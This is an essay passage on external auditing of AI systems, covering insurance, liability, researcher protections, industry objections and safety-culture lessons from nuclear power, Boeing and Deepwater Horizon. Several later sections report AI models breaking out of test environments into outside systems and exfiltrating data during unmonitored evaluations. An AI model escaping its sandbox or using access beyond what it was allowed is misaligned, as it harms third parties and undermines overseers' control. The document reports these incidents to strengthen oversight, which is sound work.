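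Private customers seem to have had some effect too. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, when no law required it, and such certificates make it easier to answer buyers' questionnaires. They are also among the easier things for a developer to offer. There is much less evidence that customers have persuaded frontier developers to let auditors examine their models or their decisions about releasing them.

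Besides a certificate, the employer who buys the ranking tool could ask for a contract that entitles it to the full audit report, impact ratios for its own applicants, notice of major updates and a refund if the tool fails a retest. A large employer might get these terms, but a small one would probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Small employers could improve their position by using a common set of terms, as hospitals and universities often do when they buy supplies jointly.

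Customers also care mainly about their own losses. An employer may be content with a tool that saves recruiters' time but unfairly rejects applicants who will never find out. Public agencies have more reason to insist on protecting outsiders, and their contracts are often large enough to make a vendor change its practices for everyone.

### What insurers can demand

An insurer that pays for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to examine the system before covering it. Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool wants $10 million of cover, and the insurer puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 3% without an audit and 1% with one. The audit lowers the expected yearly cost of claims from $300,000 to $100,000, so the insurer can cut the yearly premium by up to $200,000. The vendor would save money that year if the audit cost less than the premium cut.

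Some insurers already test AI systems before covering them. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer cover for chatbot errors through insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy can pay out if a system later performs worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. AIUC's insurance for certified AI agents also depends on tests. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several other insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Such exclusions could push companies towards specialist cover and the audits that come with it, or leave them uninsured.

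Insurance has so far done little to secure frontier developers' cooperation with audits. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of at most about $300 million for new AI risks, and that insurers were reluctant to offer more. That would pay for 1.5% of a $20 billion disaster. An insurer that can lose no more than $300 million has little financial reason to investigate how losses could exceed that amount, and a developer with wealthy investors can manage without insurance.

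Lawmakers could give insurers more influence over developers by making insurance compulsory. American nuclear operators must carry liability cover, and their insurers send engineers to inspect the plants. AI insurers would first need enough data to price each developer's risk. With few past claims to learn from, they might charge every developer much the same premium, so a careful developer would save little by having an audit.

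### Lawsuits and the offer of legal protection

The threat of a lawsuit can lead a developer to change its product quickly. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. About a week later, the company announced that it would introduce parental controls within a month, though it may have planned them before the lawsuit. A developer can make this kind of change without giving an auditor access.

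A law can link lawsuits to audits more directly. In many injury cases, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Early drafts of California's SB 813 would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken such care, making these cases harder to win. If a developer has a 40% chance of losing a $20 million claim and certification halves that chance, the certificate cuts its expected loss by $4 million, far more than most audits cost.

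The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but not to choose a strict certifier. A certificate from a lenient one would have given the same protection, and the people the model injured would have suffered the consequences of a careless audit. The enacted law treats an audit only as relevant evidence. This is a weaker incentive but a better one, because a thorough audit should persuade a court more than a superficial one.

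Audit evidence can also hurt the company that pays for it. If the auditor warns that the medical assistant misses unusual heart attacks and the company does nothing, a patient's lawyer can use the report to show that the company knew. Some companies will prefer not to commission an audit, or will have their lawyers commission it so that they can try to keep it confidential. Laws that make audits compulsory and impose a duty to publish, as in Illinois, limit these options.

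The Illinois law does not let private citizens sue over violations, but it preserves their rights under other laws. A lawyer could therefore try to use a published audit report in an ordinary negligence case. As Transformer points out, published safety policies may also help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. If most developers test for a danger before release, a developer that skips the test will have a harder time defending that decision.

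### Protecting outside researchers

Researchers can test a publicly available service without an invitation, but the company can suspend their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of use. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertisements on the platform. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for AI research, under which companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith. More than 300 researchers, journalists and others signed a letter supporting the proposal.

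American law gives such researchers partial protection. In a case brought by Christian Sandvig, a pioneer of algorithm audits, and other researchers, a federal court ruled in 2020 that breaking a website's terms of use is not by itself a crime under the main federal hacking law. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law for research into AI bias and other harmful outputs, partly because it thought copyright law was not the researchers' main obstacle.

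The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to certain data. In December 2025, the EU fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. It is too early to tell whether the fine will make other companies more open.

The best evidence that outside research changes what developers do is still the Gender Shades audit. All three companies it named released new versions of their products afterward. Legal protection for outside researchers, known as a safe harbor, would preserve a check whose timing and scope companies cannot control, though it would not give researchers model weights or internal records. The protection needs conditions so that criminals cannot claim it by calling themselves researchers. It could require researchers to report dangerous faults privately first, avoid other users' data, and stop once they can demonstrate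 a fault.

### The industry's objections

Companies object to the cost of compulsory audits, the exposure of their secrets and the prospect of different rules in every state.

The cost argument is strongest for small companies. A $300,000 audit would take 15% of the revenue of a vendor with $2 million in sales. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a basic audit would cost the smallest company that Illinois covers about 0.1% of its revenue. Staff time and delayed launches may cost a frontier developer more than the fee. Companies can also reasonably object to paying for tests that measure little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment but acknowledges that it "remains notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. This is a reason to let auditors change their methods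 from year to year, but hardly a reason to delay audits, since auditors need to do real audits to improve their methods.

Illinois uses reading rooms, confidentiality rules and redactions to protect companies' secrets. These address most of the legitimate concerns about disclosure, and the secure methods of access described earlier could address more. The larger risk now is that companies redact too much. If a state official could read the full report in a secure room, they could check whether each redaction was necessary.

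Many in the industry object to conflicting state rules. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two laws on AI auditors because they could further fragment regulation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes an emerging patchwork of state rules. In 2025 the Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and OpenAI argued for national rules instead of California's SB 53. Anthropic also preferred federal rules but replied that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

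So far, the state laws on frontier AI are similar enough that a developer could use much of the same documentation in California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two. Illinois also bars its cities from adding their own rules for frontier models. A developer can comply with a federal law instead once the state designates it as equivalent, but only if that law requires comparable independent audits.

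AB 1 would strengthen the objection. A developer could have evaluators from California in its offices all year, a separate auditor for Illinois and perhaps a licensed federal auditor twice a year, all asking for the same records. States could avoid most of this duplication by accepting one another's audits if the scope, access and independence meet their own requirements. Congress could also set a national minimum and let states add to it, as the coalition that wrote to the Senate in September proposed.

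Some developers now support national requirements. In September 2026, OpenAI backed both of California's auditor laws and asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. Supporting the California laws committed it to little, because neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. AB 1 would be a more demanding test of its position.

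## How industry culture affects audits

Whether engineers write down their doubts about a release, and whether managers read them, depends on the company's safety culture. No law can compel either, though Illinois can make a developer hand its records to an auditor. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear companies inspect one another, defines safety culture as the values and behaviours that make nuclear safety "the overriding priority". An auditor cannot observe values, but can check whether staff report problems, whether bad news reaches the people who decide, whether the company delays releases because of it, and whether it fixes the problems it finds.

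### What each behaviour tells an auditor

If engineers at the company that makes the medical assistant log every missed emergency they notice, the auditor can start from that log. If they are afraid to record them, the log will be short, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the assistant misses few emergencies.

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US national commission's 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes a March 2010 survey of the oil rig's crew, in which 46% said that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The reviewers still found the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. About five weeks later, the well blew out and 11 people died. The survey was a reason to suspect that the rig's safety records were incomplete, though it does not show that fear caused the accident.

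Reported problems also have to reach someone who can act on them. Halliburton, the contractor that prepared the cement for the well, had repeatedly seen it fail in its own laboratory tests, yet its managers let the job go ahead. An auditor who looked only at the laboratory would have found a working testing programme. Senior managers can also receive reports that measure the wrong things. BP, which operated the well, had reported a 75% fall in injuries and spills since 1999. But after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, investigators found that BP measured and rewarded the prevention of ordinary workplace injuries, not the control of major hazards.

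Delays are informative because they cost money. A developer that has never postponed anything for safety has either been lucky or does not act on warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a month in which the company froze changes to its training environments because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. An auditor could look for the date of the first warning and see how long the company took to freeze changes.

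An auditor can judge from unfixed findings how the company is likely to treat the next report. After three accidents at the Grangemouth refinery in 2000, BP's chief executive told staff that the company would learn from them. Investigators of the later accident at BP's Texas City refinery concluded that BP had not made the necessary changes across its refineries.

### Compliance on paper

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that many audits are rituals. Auditors seldom have time to check the work itself, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation learns to produce records that are easy to audit, and both sides can complete the audit without changing what staff do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on Power and counts audits that focus on the model among the AI industry's "unvalidated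 risk-reduction rituals".

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman reached a similar view by studying employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. The laws banned discrimination but gave few details about what employers had to do, so employers wrote policies and opened equal-opportunity offices. Edelman and colleagues studied about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated these measures as evidence of fair treatment. Employers thus helped define what compliance meant, as platforms in the EU can when auditors adopt the platforms' definitions of vague legal terms.

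Some of these measures did change practice. In 2006 the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared the diversity programmes of 708 American workplaces with the make-up of their management over three decades. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible for progress did the most.

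Ratings of AI companies can also reward paperwork. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for having "a strong risk culture", noting that its framework mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. Reading the frameworks was appropriate because the study set out to rate them, but a buyer could easily take the score as evidence of how the company's engineers behave. Another company could earn the same score by adding a paragraph to its framework.

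The best reply to the sceptics is that paperwork can bind a company later, though only if its promises are specific. If the medical assistant's company writes that it will not release a version that misses more than 0.5% of emergencies, an engineer can cite the rule in a meeting and a patient's lawyer can quote it in court. The Federal Trade Commission's case against TRUSTe relied on TRUSTe's own promise of yearly checks.

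Power's theory is also hard to disprove, since a sceptic can call any record a ritual. The Gujarat experiment is evidence against the theory's strongest version, because the same kind of report became much more accurate under the new rules.

### Peer review in American nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated said the industry had to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying stricter regulation. The nuclear companies founded INPO that December. As *Changing Business as Usual* describes it, INPO's system worked like this around 2010:

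1. Every two years, a team of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site. About a third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection.
2. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data and two weeks there, watching staff at work and in simulators. It examined safety culture and wrote a report instead of filling in a checklist.
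3. INPO graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. The company set out its corrections, and INPO followed them up.
4. Once a year, INPO's president showed all the grades to the 26 chief executives in a closed room. Anyone whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

The companies accepted this because another accident at any plant could have turned the public and Congress against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees described them in the title of his 1994 book as *Hostages of Each Other*. They also had financial reasons, since their shared insurer saw the grades and charged well-rated sites less, and INPO warned that a company suspended from membership would have trouble getting insurance. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who understood the plants.

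A regulator also backed INPO. In the 1980s, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down, INPO condemned the owner's plan to restart it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

By INPO's figures, a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, while most had none by 2007. Workers' collective radiation dose fell to about a seventh of what it had been. But INPO was reporting on its own success, and federal regulation also became stricter over the same period. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements, whose members learned to diagnose each plant's faults.

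Peer review also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor. INPO, whose own teams evaluated plants about every two years, blamed shortfalls in the plant's safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little scepticism and asked whether the industry's funding compromises it.

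INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, which probably makes staff more candid. Its reviews help companies improve, but they give the public, including people who live near a plant, much less assurance than a published audit could.

### How delegated certification failed at Boeing

Under a programme that Congress required, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of aircraft certification to manufacturers, as Good Morning America explains. Boeing employees therefore checked parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. They knew the aircraft well, but Boeing paid and managed them.

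Boeing was rushing to develop the 737 MAX because Airbus had already launched a more fuel-efficient aircraft. It also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The MAX had new control software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this test and did not tell the agency.

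Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing argued to regulators that the system's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the version on the MAX differed in important ways. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the investigators, 39% of respondents with delegated duties reported undue pressure.

The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the 737 Max crashes on faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency among Boeing's managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the investigators also found that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

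The committee's Democratic majority produced the report, and not everyone blamed delegation itself. In January 2020, experts appointed by the transportation secretary judged the system basically sound. Flying had also become much safer during the decades in which manufacturers did this work. The case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on delegates who fear their managers, and on a regulator that does not check them, than against delegation itself.

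The US Navy protects its safety checks by dividing authority. After it lost the submarine *Thresher* and 129 people in 1963, it created a certification programme called SUBSAFE. The managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved, while another office enforces the safety rules. From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about every three years. By 2011 it had not lost one with a SUBSAFE certificate, though unlike AI companies, the Navy has no competitor trying to launch first.

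### Which industry AI resembles

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because both could cause a catastrophe. But AI developers have a lot in common with Boeing in the conditions that determine whether outside checks work.

| | Nuclear operators after 1979 | Boeing and the 737 MAX | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
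|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Mostly regional utilities with few direct rivals | A race with Airbus | A race among several developers |
| If one company fails badly | The whole industry may suffer | Airlines can turn to Airbus | Regulators may act against all; customers can switch |
| Power behind the checks | A regulator that can close plants, and a shared insurer | A regulator that relied partly on Boeing's staff | In the United States, mainly publicity and modest fines |
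| How fast the product changes | Over decades | Over years | Over weeks or months |

AI companies also seem to feel that a failure at one of them can hurt the others. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records.

An AI version of INPO, such as the testing body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed, would face problems that the nuclear companies largely avoided. Inspectors on loan from rivals would see trade secrets, and cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law. The oil industry raised both concerns after Deepwater Horizon. The commission that investigated the spill wanted any new safety institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but in 2011 the industry set up its safety institute inside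 the lobby group.

Peer review without a regulator is also fragile. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### What AI auditors report about their work

Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published the first broad survey of the field, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, in 2022. They identified 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or related to algorithm audits, received 152 anonymous replies to a questionnaire, and interviewed ten leading practitioners. They recommended requiring independent audits against clear standards, publishing key findings, and formally evaluating auditors. The survey predates enforcement of New York City's hiring-tool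 law, so it describes auditors who worked largely without legal backing.

For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 assurance professionals and experts. The interviewees broadly agreed that the job requires technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but not on how much of each. They wanted standards to make their work consistent, but some said that in practice standards often limit what an assessment can cover. This fits Power's theory, since an auditor with a fixed list has less reason to look beyond it. Groves and colleagues conclude that certifying auditors will not be enough, and that the profession also needs strong norms and its own ethical culture. The study can identify problems, but 15 interviews are too few to show how common they are.

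Auditors give more direct evidence when they disclose the terms they worked under. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they based their review for METR solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, outsiders might never have heard of it. METR expects different terms in future.

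Buck says assessors also face pressure from company staff. The website AI Lab Watch initially rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little about it. Some Google DeepMind employees then said they found the site less credible. Strict assessors can therefore lose influence with the people best placed to fix the problem, but being lenient rewards companies for staying silent. Buck adds that Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, so it could survive losing them.

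### What Anthropic and the UK AISI disclosed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out on 30 July, a week after the company started its search. Anthropic had stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day and found three break-ins by the second. Neither of the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed anything, so it could perhaps have kept quiet. This is good evidence that people inside the company passed on bad news quickly once someone looked for it. But the earliest break-in dated from April, and nobody had noticed the break-ins for months.

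The first account also put Anthropic's models in a fairly good light by describing the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September Anthropic largely withdrew that explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on the model's own statements. Outside review had already helped before it formally began, because Anthropic found the fourth break-in while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

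Anthropic also disclosed that its human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the company used those environments for longer than it should have. An auditor who checked only whether a warning system existed would have missed the problem.

Evaluators need a safety culture as much as developers do, as a failure in the UK AISI's own testing shows. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, and nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it conceded that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

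Both organisations chose what to publish, so their candour on some points does not show that they were candid on all. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face incident lacked self-reflection about decisions and safety culture, and found the outside investigators' report far more revealing. This is one critic's opinion, but Anthropic's experience also suggests that involving outsiders can reveal more, since preparing for them turned up something the company had missed.

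A clean record doesn't prove much, because a developer that has reported no incidents may not have searched its records. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses patterns across the industry.

### How an auditor can assess culture

The nuclear industry has assessed safety culture for decades. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes how teams of international experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency examine a plant's leadership commitment, training, risk-reporting systems, and resource allocation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that researchers want such audits to become common among advanced AI developers, and Brundage and colleagues include culture in their periodic reviews.

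The most useful method is probably to trace past warnings to decisions. Suppose the auditor of the medical assistant interviews 25 engineers about the last safety problem each noticed, and finds 15 of the 25 problems in the company's log. If these problems are typical, staff record about 60% of what they notice, so the log's 300 entries represent about 500 problems. With so few interviews, the true number could be from about 380 to 780, but the auditor knows that the log is far from complete.

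The auditor then picks 40 entries at random and traces how far each one went. If 36 reached a team leader but only ten reached the person who approved the next release, team leaders are not passing on most of the bad news. They may have had good reasons to settle some of the problems themselves, so the auditor should check whether they recorded those reasons at the time. The auditor can also work backwards from a known failure. Kroll and colleagues point out that before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk from the seal that failed.

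Interviews produce better evidence if the auditor chooses the staff from a full list of employees and meets them without managers or company lawyers. Former employees may speak more freely, but only if their contracts let them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. By contrast, Anthropic's agreement with METR allows employees to share confidential information. Promises of anonymity offer less protection in small teams, where a manager can easily guess who complained.

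Whistleblower records can show how long the company took to answer each complaint, what it changed, and whether the people who complained later lost their jobs or missed promotions. An auditor can learn little from the number of complaints alone. A company with none may have no problems, or its staff may be afraid to report them, as some of the Deepwater Horizon's crew were. An anonymous survey can help the auditor tell which is true.

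### Coached staff

A company can prepare its staff for an audit by circulating likely questions, rehearsing answers and reminding employees that they stand to gain financially from the next release. Some preparation is legitimate, because employees need to know what the audit is for and what they may disclose, but it becomes coaching when the company tells them what to conclude.

Questions about opinions, such as whether safety comes first, are the easiest to rehearse. Questions about specific events, such as "Which release did you last argue against, and what happened?", are harder to prepare for because the auditor can compare the answer with emails, the log and a colleague's account. If several people use the same unusual phrase, the auditor should ask where it came from. Choosing the interviewees on the day also helps, though in a small company everyone may already have rehearsed.

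The auditor should report what the evidence showed, such as how many of the 40 warnings reached the person who approved the release, rather than grade the company's culture. INPO can use grades because it shares them mainly within the industry, but an AI company would publish a good grade on its website.
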